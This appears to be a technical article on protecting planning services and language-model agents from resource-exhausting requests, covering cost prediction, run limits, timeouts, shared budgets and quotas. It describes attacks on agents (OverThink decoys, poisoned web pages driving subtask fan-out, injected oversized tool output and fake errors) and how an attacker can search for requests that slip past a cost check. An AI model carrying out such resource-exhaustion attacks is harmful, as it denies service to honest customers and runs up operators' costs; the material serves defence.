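Random forests were the best models overall in comparisons that covered 11 solvers for satisfiability, the travelling salesperson problem and mixed integer programming, a type of optimisation. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts inputs using yes-or-no questions about their features.

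The random forest predicted running times surprisingly well on a varied set of satisfiability problems. The solver's running times differed by a factor of almost a million, but the predictions were typically wrong by a factor of less than 3. They were less accurate for the commercial solver Gurobi on a mixed set of optimisation problems, where the typical error was a factor of about 15.

Predicting planners' performance in advance is an old idea. Hutter and colleagues mention early work by Fink, who predicted how three planners' performance depended on problem size and used this to choose which planner to run and for how long. Later researchers predicted both running time and the chance of success. But success can be hard to predict from a task's structure. *Analyzing Search Topology Without Running Any Search* used simple rules based on TorchLight's output to predict whether FF and LAMA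 would solve a task, and no rule was right more often than always answering "yes".

Good features can also be slow to compute. Hutter and colleagues get some of theirs from trial runs of the solver, which last 2 seconds for the travelling salesperson problem and 5 seconds for mixed integer programming. If an ordinary delivery request takes 1 second to plan, a 5-second trial run takes longer than planning the request.

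An operator could train the same kind of model to predict how many reasoning tokens a language model will use. This predictor might catch a difficult puzzle in the user's message, but it couldn't account for one on a web page that the agent hasn't opened yet. To catch an OverThink decoy, the operator would have to repeat the prediction each time new material arrives.

### Finding requests that the model underestimates

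An average error tells an operator little about an attacker, who can look for the largest errors. He can use Fravel and colleagues' guided search with a different score:

score = actual running time ÷ predicted running time.

An attacker discards every candidate request that the service would refuse and keeps the remaining ones that run longest. Without the operator's model for predicting cost, the attacker can train one on the same open-source planner, or send test requests and see which ones the service refuses.

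If the model's errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with the spread that Hutter and colleagues measured for satisfiability, about one input in 100,000 would take more than 100 times as long as predicted. An operator might never see one by chance. An attacker could test 100,000 random inputs at one second each in about 28 processor hours, which cost less than a dollar at 3 cents an hour. Guided search would probably need fewer tests. Extreme errors may also be more common than a bell curve predicts, which would make the attack easier.

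The operator can add each missed attack to the training data, but the attacker can then search for another. The model may also help attackers elsewhere, since Hutter and colleagues list generating hard test inputs as one of its uses.

### False rejections and missed attacks

Any check that makes mistakes will refuse some honest customers and admit some attacks, and the operator has to choose a balance. Suppose the delivery service receives 10,000 requests a day. Of these, 9,980 are honest and take one second on average, and 20 are hostile and run until the service stops them after ten minutes. The error rates below are invented, but show how the trade-off works:

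| Refuse if predicted time is over | Honest requests refused | Hostile requests admitted | Processor time used by hostile requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 499 (5%) | 2 (10%) | 20 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 100 (1%) | 6 (30%) | 1 hour |
| 60 seconds | 10 (0.1%) | 12 (60%) | 2 hours |
| No check | 0 | 20 (100%) | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Without a check, the 20 hostile requests use more processor time than all the honest ones together. But with the strictest threshold, about 96% of the customers the service refuses are honest, because honest requests are so much more common. Overall accuracy is also a misleading measure of the check, because a check that admitted every request would be right 99.8% of the time.

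Lowering the threshold from 60 seconds to 10 seconds turns away 90 more honest customers a day to save one hour of processor time, worth about 3 cents at the price used above. This makes sense only if the hostile requests are keeping other customers waiting. With four planners, the service has 96 hours of processor time a day and can spare the extra hour. An operator could use a high threshold on normal days and lower it when requests start to queue. The operator should also count the time the check takes. Five-second trial runs on 10,000 requests would take almost 14 hours, about four times as long as the attacks they were meant to prevent.

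The figures in the table apply to an attacker who doesn't know how the check works. Once he finds a request that passes the check, he can keep sending it, and his success rate rises from 10% or 30% to nearly 100%. The service could remember slow requests and refuse exact copies, but the attacker can rename the packages or list them in a different order, which leaves the task just as hard for many planners.

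### What to do with a flagged request

Refusing a flagged request uses the least computing time, but each mistaken refusal turns away an honest customer. Giving the reason for a refusal helps honest customers correct their requests. It also helps attackers find the threshold, although they could learn much the same by sending gradually larger requests. Cha and colleagues suggest showing users the estimated cost while they are still writing a query, which would prevent many accidental large requests.

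The service can instead ask the user to narrow the request. Splitting 20 deliveries into two requests of 10 reduces the state space from 1.9 × 10²⁵ states to two spaces of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ states each. The two plans may need more driving than one plan for all 20, but many customers would accept that. The service can also ask whether any valid plan will do and whether every restriction is necessary. If the user is another agent, it may keep rewording the same request, so the service also has to limit how often it asks.

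The service can also run flagged requests with a shorter time limit. If the limit is ten seconds instead of ten minutes, the 18 attacks that the strictest threshold catches use at most 3 minutes of processor time instead of 3 hours. Most of the 499 honest customers that threshold flags by mistake would still get their plans, because their requests finish within ten seconds. False alarms therefore do much less harm than they would if the service refused flagged requests, so the operator can set a stricter threshold.

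## Step limits, timeouts and answers that survive interruption

An admission check will miss some computationally hard requests, so the operator also needs a way to stop them once they are running. A run limit caps the steps, time, memory or tokens that one run may use. The delivery service already has one, which stops every planner after ten minutes. A limit protects the service only if it applies to the resource that the request uses up and the program that enforces it can stop the run.

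### What each limit counts

| Limit | What it measures | Same result on every run? | What it leaves unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded states | States whose successors the planner has generated | Yes, with the same planner, settings and random seed | Grounding, and the time each state takes |
| Search depth | Actions in the sequence the planner is exploring | Yes, under the same conditions | The number of sequences within that depth |
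| Processor time | Time the processor spends on the run | Roughly, on the same machine | Waiting, and work on other machines |
| Elapsed time | Time on the clock | No, it depends on how busy the machine is | Work that continues after the caller stops waiting |
| Memory | Memory the run occupies | Roughly | Slow searches that store little |
| Output tokens | Text in one model response | No, if the model chooses words partly at random | Input tokens and the work of tools |
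| Agent turns | Passes through the agent loop | No, for the same reason | The number and cost of tool calls in each turn |

A limit on expanded states makes complaints easy to investigate, because the operator can repeat the run and get the same result, but it doesn't limit time. If each state takes 0.1 milliseconds, 100,000 states take ten seconds. If a customer has registered so many addresses that each state takes 100 milliseconds, the same number of states takes almost three hours. The count also starts only when the search begins, so it excludes grounding and the 30 seconds of preparation that LAMA needed on Rieffel and colleagues' smallest navigation tasks.

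A depth limit allows even more computation. In the delivery service, up to 57 actions are possible in a state, so a limit of 10 actions still allows as many as 57¹⁰, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁷, sequences. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a similar limit for web applications that ends workflows when they start one another too many times in a row. A workflow that starts 1,000 others side by side adds only one level toward this limit.

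Waiting customers care about elapsed time, but limiting it can let an attack cause honest requests to fail. Suppose an honest request needs 5 seconds of processor time and the service stops any run after 10 seconds of elapsed time. If 16 runs share four processor cores equally, each gets a quarter of a core, so the honest request would take 20 seconds and be stopped before it finished. A limit on processor time would let it finish. But a run waiting for a web service uses almost no processor time, so under that limit alone it could wait forever. The operator therefore needs both limits.

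LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, limits an agent's "super-steps" rather than its turns. According to LangChain's *Graph API overview*, parts of the agent that run in parallel share one super-step, and parts that run in sequence use separate ones. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked how an agent could make 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without exceeding a limit of 50. The answer was that each model call takes one super-step, while all the tools that the model calls together share one, so the run had used only 33 to 35. Even 1,000 tools called at once would use only one super-step.

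### Stopping a run from outside

A program that enforces its own time limit may be unable to check the clock during a long step. LangChain's *TimeoutPolicy* warns that in the Python version of LangGraph, if a step keeps the processor busy without pausing, the timeout takes effect only once the step lets other code run. A planner running inside the agent's own process with a one-minute timeout might therefore run for an hour. LangChain says the JavaScript version discards the late result and reports a timeout, but can't interrupt the blocking work.

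The operating system can stop a program that never checks how long it has been running. The operator runs the planner as a separate process and sets its limits before it starts, for example with the standard command `ulimit`. Fast Downward's developers discussed using this command for tests in 2017. When a process on Linux reaches its limit on processor time, the system sends it a SIGXCPU signal, which the process can catch in order to save its results. If the process keeps running until it reaches a second, higher limit, the system kills it.

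This limit applies to each process separately, so if a planner starts ten child processes, each has its own allowance. Killing the parent may leave the children running, and a hostile request could then keep the processors busy after the agent has reported a timeout. To prevent this, the operator can put the planner and all its descendants in a Linux control group, set one memory limit for the whole group, and kill everything in it at once. A control group covers only processes on its own machine, so if the agent has sent a job to a solver elsewhere, it also has to cancel the job there.

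Some limits don't work on every system. According to Fast Downward's *Exit Codes*, the planner can't report a timeout on Windows because it relies on SIGXCPU. In *memory limits not enforced on Mac OS; add driver exit codes*, malte (2018) reported that the planner ignored its memory limit on Apple's computers. The list of exit codes now includes one for unsupported features and gives this limit as an example, so an operator at least finds out that the protection is missing.

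### Default limits in planners and agent frameworks

Many systems set no limit unless the operator does. The table includes Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's toolkits for building agents. The toolkit entries describe the 2025 versions.

| System | Default limit | What happens at a limit |
|---|---|---|
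| Fast Downward, A* search | None | The planner exits with a code for time or memory |
| PDDL4J's version of FF | 600 seconds | The planner stops |
| Z3 | None | The solver answers "unknown" |
| LangGraph for JavaScript | 25 super-steps | The framework raises an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns | The toolkit raises an error |
| Claude Agent SDK | None | The toolkit returns a result marked as an error |

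The figure for FF comes from *Running Planners from Command line*, from the planner library PDDL4J. PDDL4J's timeout shows that an operator can't assume two versions of the same planner have the same limits. A simple LangGraph agent that alternates between model calls and tools can make 12 model calls in 25 super-steps.

The limit in force may also differ from the one the developer set. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reported that a limit of 100 worked on a local machine, but the deployed agent still stopped at 25. A deployed limit higher than intended would leave the service unprotected. An operator can check the limit by running a deliberate endless loop on the deployed agent and seeing when it stops. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives an example of such a loop, in which two steps keep leading to each other.

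LangGraph also offers optional time limits, described in LangChain's *Fault tolerance*. A run timeout limits how long one attempt at a step can take. An idle timeout stops the attempt only if it makes no progress for a set time. By default, every new token or tool call counts as progress, so the hostile tool server that Zhou and colleagues built would not trigger an idle timeout while the model kept writing. Retries weaken the run timeout too, because LangGraph's default retry rule covers timeouts and the clock restarts with each attempt. If the developer allows three attempts, a step with a 60-second timeout can run for three minutes.

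### What a stopped run means

When a planner reaches its limit, the operator learns only that it found no plan within the limit. A plan may still exist. Fast Downward distinguishes the possible outcomes with exit codes, including these:

| Code | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | The planner found a plan |
| 11 | The planner proved that no plan exists within the current cost bound |
| 12 | The search ended without finding a plan |
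| 22 | The search ran out of memory |
| 23 | The search ran out of time |

Even these codes can fail to show that a search has proved the goal impossible. Only hill climbing currently uses code 11. An A* search that has examined every reachable state without finding the goal has proved this, but it apparently ends with code 12, the same code as a search that skipped part of the state space.

Programs that call a planner can lose more of this information. In a 2012 report to Fast Downward's developers, a user described a program that treated an exit status of zero as success. When the planner ran out of memory, the program concluded that the planner had run normally and found no plan. Messages about plan quality are also easy to misread. A reply in *Newbe question about searches* explains that a report of no better solution usually means only that the planner couldn't find one. It proves that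 none exists only if the planner's settings guarantee optimal plans. The reply also explains that part of a portfolio can time out early because it gets only a share of the total time, such as six minutes for a component that receives 1% of a ten-hour limit.

Mistaking a timeout for proof that no plan exists is more serious when a language model calls the planner, because the model may tell the customer that the delivery is impossible, or drop the fuel limit to make it possible. An attacker who slows the planners could therefore cause false refusals for honest customers. L2P, a library that connects language models to Fast Downward, lists the planner's exit codes separately, so the software around the model can distinguish the outcomes. The result passed to the model should also state which outcome occurred and what it means, for example "stopped after 60 seconds, no plan found, a plan may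 exist".

### Partial work and completed actions

A stopped agent may have useful results that its caller never sees. When LangGraph reaches its super-step limit, it raises an error instead of returning the work so far. The reply to nirgi suggests saving the agent's state after each super-step, or ending the run earlier with separate limits on model calls and tool calls. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a counter of remaining steps, which the agent can check so that it finishes in time. A saved run can also continue later with a higher limit, but if the service does this automatically, the limit no longer protects it.

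Actions the agent has already taken need more care. Suppose the delivery agent orders truck 1 to leave the depot, and a timeout stops the agent before confirmation arrives. The truck may or may not have left. LangGraph saves progress only between super-steps, so a retry repeats the whole interrupted super-step and may send a second order.

LangChain recommends attaching an idempotency key to each such order, a label that stays the same when the agent repeats the order, so the receiving system can recognise the duplicate and ignore it. The agent has to build the key from information it saved earlier, such as the delivery number. If it generates a new key during the step, the retry will generate another, and the receiving system will treat the two requests as different orders. The receiving system also has to support these keys, and many don't.

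After a timeout, the agent should therefore first query the dispatch system for the truck's location. If the truck has left, the agent can make a new plan from the truck's present position or call it back. Calling the truck back is a compensating action, which counteracts an earlier action without erasing it, since the fuel already used can't be recovered. Some actions have no good compensation, so an agent shouldn't start them until it has a complete plan. This matters most for planners that output the first actions of a long plan before working out the rest.

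### Plans that improve while time remains

An anytime algorithm returns the best answer it has found so far whenever it is stopped. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in 1988 in work on planning under time pressure. For the delivery service, the planner could begin with a plan in which one truck delivers the packages one by one, then search for shorter plans and keep the best. If the ten minutes run out, the customer gets a valid plan that may use more fuel than necessary.

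Linköping University's *Running Planners* describes planners that produce an initial plan and improve it until the user interrupts them. The planning competitions of 2011 and 2014 rewarded the best plans that satisficing planners found within 30 minutes.

Shlomo Zilberstein's work on anytime algorithms uses performance profiles, which record how good the answer usually is after each amount of computing time. If the profile shows that most of the improvement comes in the first 20 seconds, the operator can lower the limit from ten minutes to 20 seconds and customers will usually get answers that are almost as good. An attacker's request may not follow the profile, but the limit still stops it after 20 seconds.

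Some planners need to know their time limit in advance and return nothing useful if stopped early. An operator can still make such a planner interruptible by running it repeatedly with limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. After the first run, whenever the interruption comes, the longest completed run will have lasted at least a quarter of the total time so far.

None of this helps until the planner has found its first plan. An attacker can choose a goal for which any plan is hard to find, or a goal that no plan can achieve.

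### Accepting a slightly worse plan

An operator can also let the planner stop once it has a plan that is nearly as good as the best. In bounded-suboptimal search, the quantity being minimised, such as fuel, may be at most *w* times its lowest possible value. With *w* = 1.5, the planner may return a plan that uses 60 litres of fuel if the best plan uses 40.

The planner doesn't need to know the cost of the cheapest plan to guarantee that its own plan costs at most *w* times as much. Fickert, Gu and Ruml (2022) explain why in *New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search*. As long as the heuristic never overestimates, the lowest *f* among the states waiting for expansion, *f*_min, can't exceed the cost of the cheapest plan. A plan that costs at most *w* × *f*_min is therefore within the bound.

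The best-known method is weighted A*, which gives more weight to the heuristic:

*f*′(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *w* × *h*(*s*).

States close to the goal now look better than states near the start, so the search moves towards the goal sooner. In Gripper with 16 balls, ordinary A* has to expand 5,046,269 states if the heuristic is always too low by 1. With *w* = 1.5, each action on a shortest plan lowers *f*′ by 0.5, so the search follows one of these plans almost directly and expands about 50 states. The guarantee allows a plan of up to 70 actions, but the search finds one with the minimum of 47.

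Results are less impressive on a wider range of tasks. *Suboptimal Heuristic Search* (Ruml) reports tests on 1,652 competition tasks with *w* = 1.5. Weighted A* solved 995. RR-d, a newer method that alternates between three ways of choosing the next state, solved 1,025 and needed about a third fewer expansions on the tasks that all the methods solved. Fickert and colleagues gave each run 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory, and even with these generous limits the best method failed on 627 tasks. A bound on plan quality also doesn't help when the goal is impossible.

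### Planning for a deadline

If the planner knows its deadline, it can avoid starting on parts of the search it has no time to finish. Deadline-aware search, which Ruml describes, does this as follows:

1. It estimates how many more actions a plan could need and still be within reach before the deadline.
2. It takes the waiting state with the lowest *f*.
3. If this is a goal state that improves on the best plan so far, it saves the plan.
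4. If the state seems close enough to the goal, it expands the state. Otherwise it sets the state aside.
5. If no states are waiting, it brings back some of those it set aside.
6. It repeats these steps until the deadline, then returns the best plan.

Suppose the planner has six seconds left and expands 10,000 states per second, so it can expand 60,000 more. It also measures how many other expansions usually happen between generating a state and expanding it. If that number is 2,000, the planner can search only about 30 actions deeper before time runs out. It therefore sets aside a state that seems to be 35 actions from the goal, even if that state might lead to the best plan.

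These numbers are estimates, and an attacker can choose a task for which they are wrong. The planner will still stop at the deadline, but it may not have found a plan by then.

Real-time search goes further and chooses only the next action, by a fixed deadline. The planner looks a limited distance ahead, the agent acts, and the planner starts again from the new state. A customer can't delay any single decision past its deadline, but the agent may take an action that turns out to be a mistake, such as sending a truck somewhere without enough fuel to return.

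### When more computation is worth its cost

A fixed time limit treats all requests alike, although another minute of search may be worth much more for some than for others. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating computation as an action with costs and benefits of its own. Its value is

expected improvement in the agent's decision − cost of the time it takes.

Suppose the delivery company loses $1 for every minute its trucks wait for a plan. If another minute of search has a one-in-four chance of saving 8 litres of fuel at $2 each, the expected saving is $4, so the planner should continue. If the chance later falls to 2% and the possible saving to 5 litres, the expected saving is 20 cents, so the planner should stop. When other customers are waiting, the cost of a minute also includes their delay.

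The planner has to estimate these chances from its heuristic and its progress so far. On a hostile task, the search may keep appearing close to finding a better plan. Calculating the value of each step also takes time, which can cancel the benefit if the steps are short. The rule can save time on ordinary requests, but the operator still needs a fixed limit in case the estimates are wrong.

### Restarting an unlucky run

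Some planners and solvers make random choices, so the same request may finish quickly on one run and take very long on another. Suppose a run ends in 1 second with probability one half, and otherwise takes at least 1,000 seconds. Its mean running time is at least

½ × 1 + ½ × 1,000 = 500.5 seconds.

If the operator stops each run after 1 second and starts again with new random choices, every attempt has a 50% chance of success. Success takes two attempts on average, so the mean time falls to 2 seconds. The chance of ten failures in a row is less than one in a thousand.

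For any restart time τ, the mean total time is

(mean time per attempt, counting at most τ) ÷ (probability that an attempt finishes within τ).

Restarts help most when running times are heavy-tailed, which means that very long runs, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve. Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues found this pattern in randomised solvers for satisfiability and similar problems. As an example, suppose a run lasts longer than *t* seconds with probability 1/*t*, for *t* of at least 1. Half the runs finish within 2 seconds, but one in 1,000 takes over 1,000 seconds, and the mean is infinite. With a restart every 3 seconds, the mean total time is

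(1 + ln 3) ÷ (1 − ⅓) ≈ 3.15 seconds.

The operator usually doesn't know the best restart time. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) devised a schedule for this situation. The lengths of the runs, in some unit of time, are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

In these first 15 runs, the schedule spends 8 units of time on each of the four lengths, so it tries short runs often but still includes long ones. Luby and colleagues proved that its mean total time is at most that of the best possible schedule multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of that best time.

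Restarts fail if the request is slow for every random seed. One of Fravel and colleagues' travelling salesperson inputs ran much faster with new seeds, so restarts would probably help with it, but their scheduling input stayed slow. If every run on the scheduling input needs about 235 seconds, a service that restarts every second will never finish. Luby's schedule with a unit of 1 second would spend 2,048 seconds on failed attempts before it allowed a long enough run. It would finish after about 2,283 seconds, almost ten times as long as one uninterrupted run.

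An attacker who tests a request on many random seeds can make restarts add work for the service, so the operator should apply one time limit to all the attempts together. Some modern satisfiability solvers lose less by restarting because they keep the logical conclusions from earlier attempts. Restarts do little for A* when it has to prove a plan optimal, because random choices don't change which states it must expand.

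### Choosing the limit

The operator can base the limit on how long ordinary requests take. He records running times with a generous limit, then decides how many honest requests he is willing to stop. Suppose the delivery service receives 9,980 honest requests each day, of which 100 need more than 10 seconds, 10 need more than a minute and 1 needs more than ten minutes. Another 20 requests are hostile and never finish in time.

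| Limit | Honest requests stopped per day | Processor time spent on them | Processor time spent on hostile requests | Hostile requests per hour needed to block all four planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 17 minutes | 3 minutes | 1,440 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 240 |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 24 |

With a 10-second limit, the service wastes more time on honest requests it stops than on hostile ones. A one-minute limit stops only nine more honest requests a day than a ten-minute limit. The attacker must also send ten times as many requests to block all the planners, but can still send many requests that each stay under the limit.

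Rare slow requests are hard to measure from a small sample. If the operator sees 300 honest requests and none takes more than a minute, the true share of requests that do could still be about 1%. To be 95% confident that the share is below 0.1%, the operator needs to see about 3,000 honest requests with none over a minute. If the service used to stop every run after a minute, the operator also can't tell from old records whether the stopped requests needed slightly more than a minute or far longer.

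An attacker could exploit a time limit that the service adjusts automatically. For example, if the service sets the limit to the time within which 99.9% of recent requests finished, the attacker could send many slightly slow requests to raise it before sending the very slow ones. A person should approve any increase, or the service should have a maximum that it can't change.

A limit that is too low affects some customers more than others. The 100 honest requests over 10 seconds may come from the same few businesses, such as a hospital that always sends 40 packages with strict delivery times. Only 1% of all requests would fail, but the hospital might never get a plan. It may also resubmit the same request several times, which uses more processor time with no chance of success. The operator should check which customers reach the limit and how often. The operator could give the hospital a longer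 limit under a contract, or run its requests at night when the planners are idle.

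## Budgets shared across calls, agents and users

A run limit caps what one request can use, but an attacker can send another request as soon as the last one has started. Suppose he sends a planning service two hostile requests a second, and the service stops each run after 300 seconds. By the time it stops the first run, 600 are in progress, and from then on each new arrival replaces one that has just ended. If every run uses one processor core, the attack keeps 600 cores busy for as long as it continues. The general rule is

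worst-case load = arrival rate × cap per run.

The same rule applies to tokens. Two requests a second, each using up to 32,768 tokens, can use up to 65,536 tokens a second. At $10 per million tokens, that costs up to about $2,360 an hour.

The operator can shorten the time limit on each run or allow fewer requests, but a shorter time limit stops more legitimate requests, and a limit on the number of requests counts a one-second request the same as a 300-second one. A shared budget limits total processor time instead, even when an agent splits its work. Without one, an agent that creates 781 subtasks, each with its own 300-second limit, can use 65 hours of processor time on one request without breaking any limit.

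### Dividing one allowance among subtasks

In a hierarchical budget, all the work done for a request draws on the same allowance:

1. The service gives the request an allowance, such as 600 seconds of processor time.
2. Before a subtask or tool call starts, the service reserves part of that allowance for it. If too little is left, the call doesn't start.
3. A subtask can pass on part of its share in the same way, but it can't create any new allowance.
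4. When a subtask ends, the service deducts what it used and returns the rest to its parent.

Suppose the delivery agent splits a request into harbour deliveries and airport deliveries, and the harbour subtask first looks up the traffic. The table shows where the 600 seconds are after each step:

| Step | Main agent | Harbour subtask | Traffic lookup | Airport subtask | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
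| The request arrives | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent funds two subtasks | 100 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| The harbour subtask funds a lookup | 100 | 200 | 50 | 250 | 0 |
| The lookup uses 20 seconds | 100 | 230 | 0 | 250 | 20 |
| The harbour subtask uses 90 more and ends | 240 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 110 |
| The airport subtask uses its whole share | 240 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 360 |

Every row adds up to 600. If a poisoned web page leads the airport subtask to request 20 more subtasks of 50 seconds each, its budget covers only five of them. The harbour plan is unaffected, and the main agent has 240 seconds left to try again or report the problem.

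In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) state a conservation law for budgets, under which child agents' budgets may not add up to more than their parent's. They compared eight agent frameworks and found that all can limit iterations, but none enforces this law when agents delegate work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that the surrounding infrastructure should track the budget, so that the agent can't negotiate a larger one.

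### Mistakes that create extra allowance

Software can make mistakes even in the simple arithmetic of splitting a budget. *Concordat* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating language-model agents, reports that an early version allowed a parent agent to give a child a negative amount of time. A parent with 100 seconds that gave a child −50 would have ended up with 150.

Simultaneous calls can also exceed a budget. Suppose $1 remains and two subtasks check the balance at the same moment. Each finds enough money for an 80-cent call, and together they spend $1.60. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced this kind of error. Agents sharing an unprotected counter overspent in all 30 trials. With a lock, which lets only one subtask at a time check and reduce the balance, they overspent in none of 30 trials.

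Returning unused allowance is risky if nobody knows whether a call has finished. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may make two payments and assigns one to each of two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the agent treats the payment as failed and gives A's allowance to B, which makes another payment. Then A's original payment goes through, and the agent has made three payments instead of two.

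Zhu and Wang solve this by counting an uncertain call against the budget until the receiving system confirms what happened, or by writing the amount off permanently. The same applies to a planner on another machine, which may keep running after the agent stops waiting for it. The service should return the unused seconds only after that machine confirms that the planner has stopped. An attacker who can block replies could then tie up a request's allowance but not increase it.

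Before each call, the service also has to reserve the most tokens the call could use, because deducting them afterwards may be too late. If 1,000 tokens remain and the next response can be 16,000 tokens long, that response can far exceed the budget. Zhu and Wang point out that Ye and Tan's system has this weakness because it checks usage only between actions.

Khan's default method reserves four to six times what calls actually cost, so a request may have to wait or stop even though money remains in the budget. The method also can't guarantee a spending ceiling for reasoning models, because some providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't cover. For these models, he recommends using the provider's own limit on reasoning.

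### Alerts and accounts that refill themselves

A spending alert notifies a person but leaves the agent running. It can help when money is lost slowly. Ye and Tan describe two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days, costing their company $47,000. A daily alert would probably have caught the problem. But the accounting agent in Mandiant's report spent more than $830 a minute, so the company would have lost another $12,500 if someone had taken 15 minutes to read an alert.

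Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. He chose projects partly because they had such problems, so the cases don't show how common overspending is. He notes that the usual remedies don't stop a call before the agent has committed to it. These remedies include alerts and programs that cut off an agent after it passes a threshold.

A prepaid account doesn't cap spending if it refills automatically. If it adds $100 of credit whenever the balance falls below $20, the agent can keep spending until the payment card is refused. The operator needs a separate maximum for refills, such as $300 a day, that only a person can raise. Quotas that refill on a schedule limit the rate of use but not the total. For example, an allowance of 10 processor seconds a minute permits four hours of computing a day.

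### A token budget tested under attack

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, built a budget system for language-model agents and tested it against attacks. A trusted program called the host controls each run:

1. The host divides the request into a fixed set of subtasks, and the agent can't add more.
2. Each subtask receives a token budget once, based on what ordinary subtasks have needed. Retrying or renaming the subtask doesn't renew the budget.
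3. Every model call passes through a gateway, which reserves the call's input tokens plus the longest response allowed, and returns what the call doesn't use.
4. The host checks the company's own records to confirm that a subtask is complete before it starts any subtask that depends on it.
5. The host sets aside 10% of the run's tokens for recovering from failures. This reserve never refills, and the run can use it for at most three attempts.

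For example, a call with 5,000 input tokens and a limit of 16,000 output tokens reserves 21,000. If it uses 6,200, the gateway returns 14,800.

Chen and colleagues used 127 test tasks, mostly customer-service jobs for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks. They compared their system with an agent that had the same subtasks, tools and step limits but no token budgets, under three attacks:

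- Persistent text. Up to four times, a large block of useless text enters the conversation, and the agent resends it with later calls.
- Oversized output. One tool result contains up to 512 kibibytes of repeated text.
- False errors. Up to four tool calls return a fake timeout and an instruction to try again.

These are the average results for the model Qwen3.8-Flash, with each attack at its strongest:

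| Condition | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Change in success rate with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Persistent text | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| Oversized output | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| False errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The budgets helped most against oversized output. With budgets, token use stayed between 201,000 and 220,000 regardless of the size of the hostile result. The budgets also reduced token use under the same attack by about 74% with a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

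Under persistent text, the budgets saved tokens, but the success rate fell from 57% to 43%. An attacker who can no longer drive up token use may therefore still be able to make the task fail. The false errors were a weak test of the budgets, because four of them raised token use by only about a fifth even without budgets. A tool that never stops returning errors would be a harder test.

Across all strengths of attack, the recovery reserve raised the task success rate from 21% to 58% for persistent text, from 23% to 64% for oversized output, and from 31% to 55% for false errors.

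The budgets had little overall effect on ordinary tasks. Qwen completed 76% with or without them, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 83% to 86%. Qwen's success rate fell from 69% to 64% on shop tasks and rose from 90% to 100% on airline tasks, but each difference is only about two tasks. Telephone-company tasks used 9% more tokens with the budgets.

The system suits jobs with known steps and clear records, such as issuing a refund, better than open-ended research. It would also need changes to protect a planner, because its shared budget counts only tokens, not processor time. Chen and colleagues limit tools separately, to 120 seconds per call and 2,100 seconds for the whole run. Under the load rule, attackers who start two runs a second could still keep 4,200 going at once if each run lasts the full 2,100 seconds.

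### Stopping abnormal fan-out

Fan-out is the number of new tasks that one task creates. A sudden increase can reveal an attack before the budget runs out, so some operators add a circuit breaker, a rule that stops the run when fan-out is abnormally high.

In a demonstration by the security vendor Forcepoint that simulated a poisoned source, an agent with a circuit breaker, a call budget and a depth limit stopped after one call instead of 500. SC Media reports that the demonstration used a simulated tool and an assumed price of 2 cents per call. The result shows that these limits can stop this attack, but not which of the three is necessary or how often they would interrupt legitimate research.

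A legitimate request can also create many subtasks. If ordinary delivery requests create at most 12 subtasks, the operator might stop any task that creates more than 30, but this would block a company that supplies 200 shops. The service could instead pause the task and ask the customer to confirm. The rule must also count subtasks across the whole request, because repeated splitting can create hundreds of thousands of tasks even if no single task exceeds the limit.

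### Keeping one user from exhausting the service

Even if every request has a budget, one user can send enough requests to occupy the whole service. A quota limits how much planning time each user can consume in a given period. The delivery service's four planners provide 14,400 seconds of planning time an hour. If each customer may use 600 seconds an hour, one attacker can take at most about 4% of the total.

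An attacker can get around the quota by opening more accounts, and 24 are enough to use all 14,400 seconds. SecureLayer7's *Denial of wallet* lists automation across many accounts among the ways to exhaust quotas. The operator can make accounts harder to obtain, for example by requiring a verified company or a deposit. The operator can also make all new accounts share one planner until they have a record of ordinary use. An attacker could then crowd out other new customers, but established customers would keep three planners.

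A quota shared by all customers protects the operator's money but makes denial of service easier, because one attacker can use up the whole quota. For example, if the service stops for the day once the operator has spent $500, an attacker who uses up the $500 by nine in the morning locks out every other customer until midnight.

To prevent this, the operator can reserve part of the capacity for each customer. With 100 customers, reserving half of the planning time would guarantee each one 72 seconds an hour, enough for 72 ordinary requests. Everyone can share the other half. Companies can divide spending among their own agents in a similar way. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a product from Portal26 that sets token budgets for single agents, workflows and the whole organisation, and slows or stops agents that approach or exceed these budgets.

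A quota limits use over an hour or a day, but customers also compete for planners at any moment. With a single queue, an attacker who sends 1,000 requests puts them all ahead of the next honest customer. A fair queue keeps a separate line for each user and takes requests from each line in turn, so most of the attacker's requests wait behind each other. It should compare users by the processor time they have used, because one of the attacker's requests may run 600 times as long as an ordinary one.

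Under a fair queue, an attacker can still occupy all four planners when no one else is waiting, and the next customer may have to wait ten minutes for one to become free. Letting each account run only one request at a time prevents this, unless the attacker has at least four accounts. If 99 fake accounts and one honest customer are waiting, the honest customer gets only 1% of the planning time.

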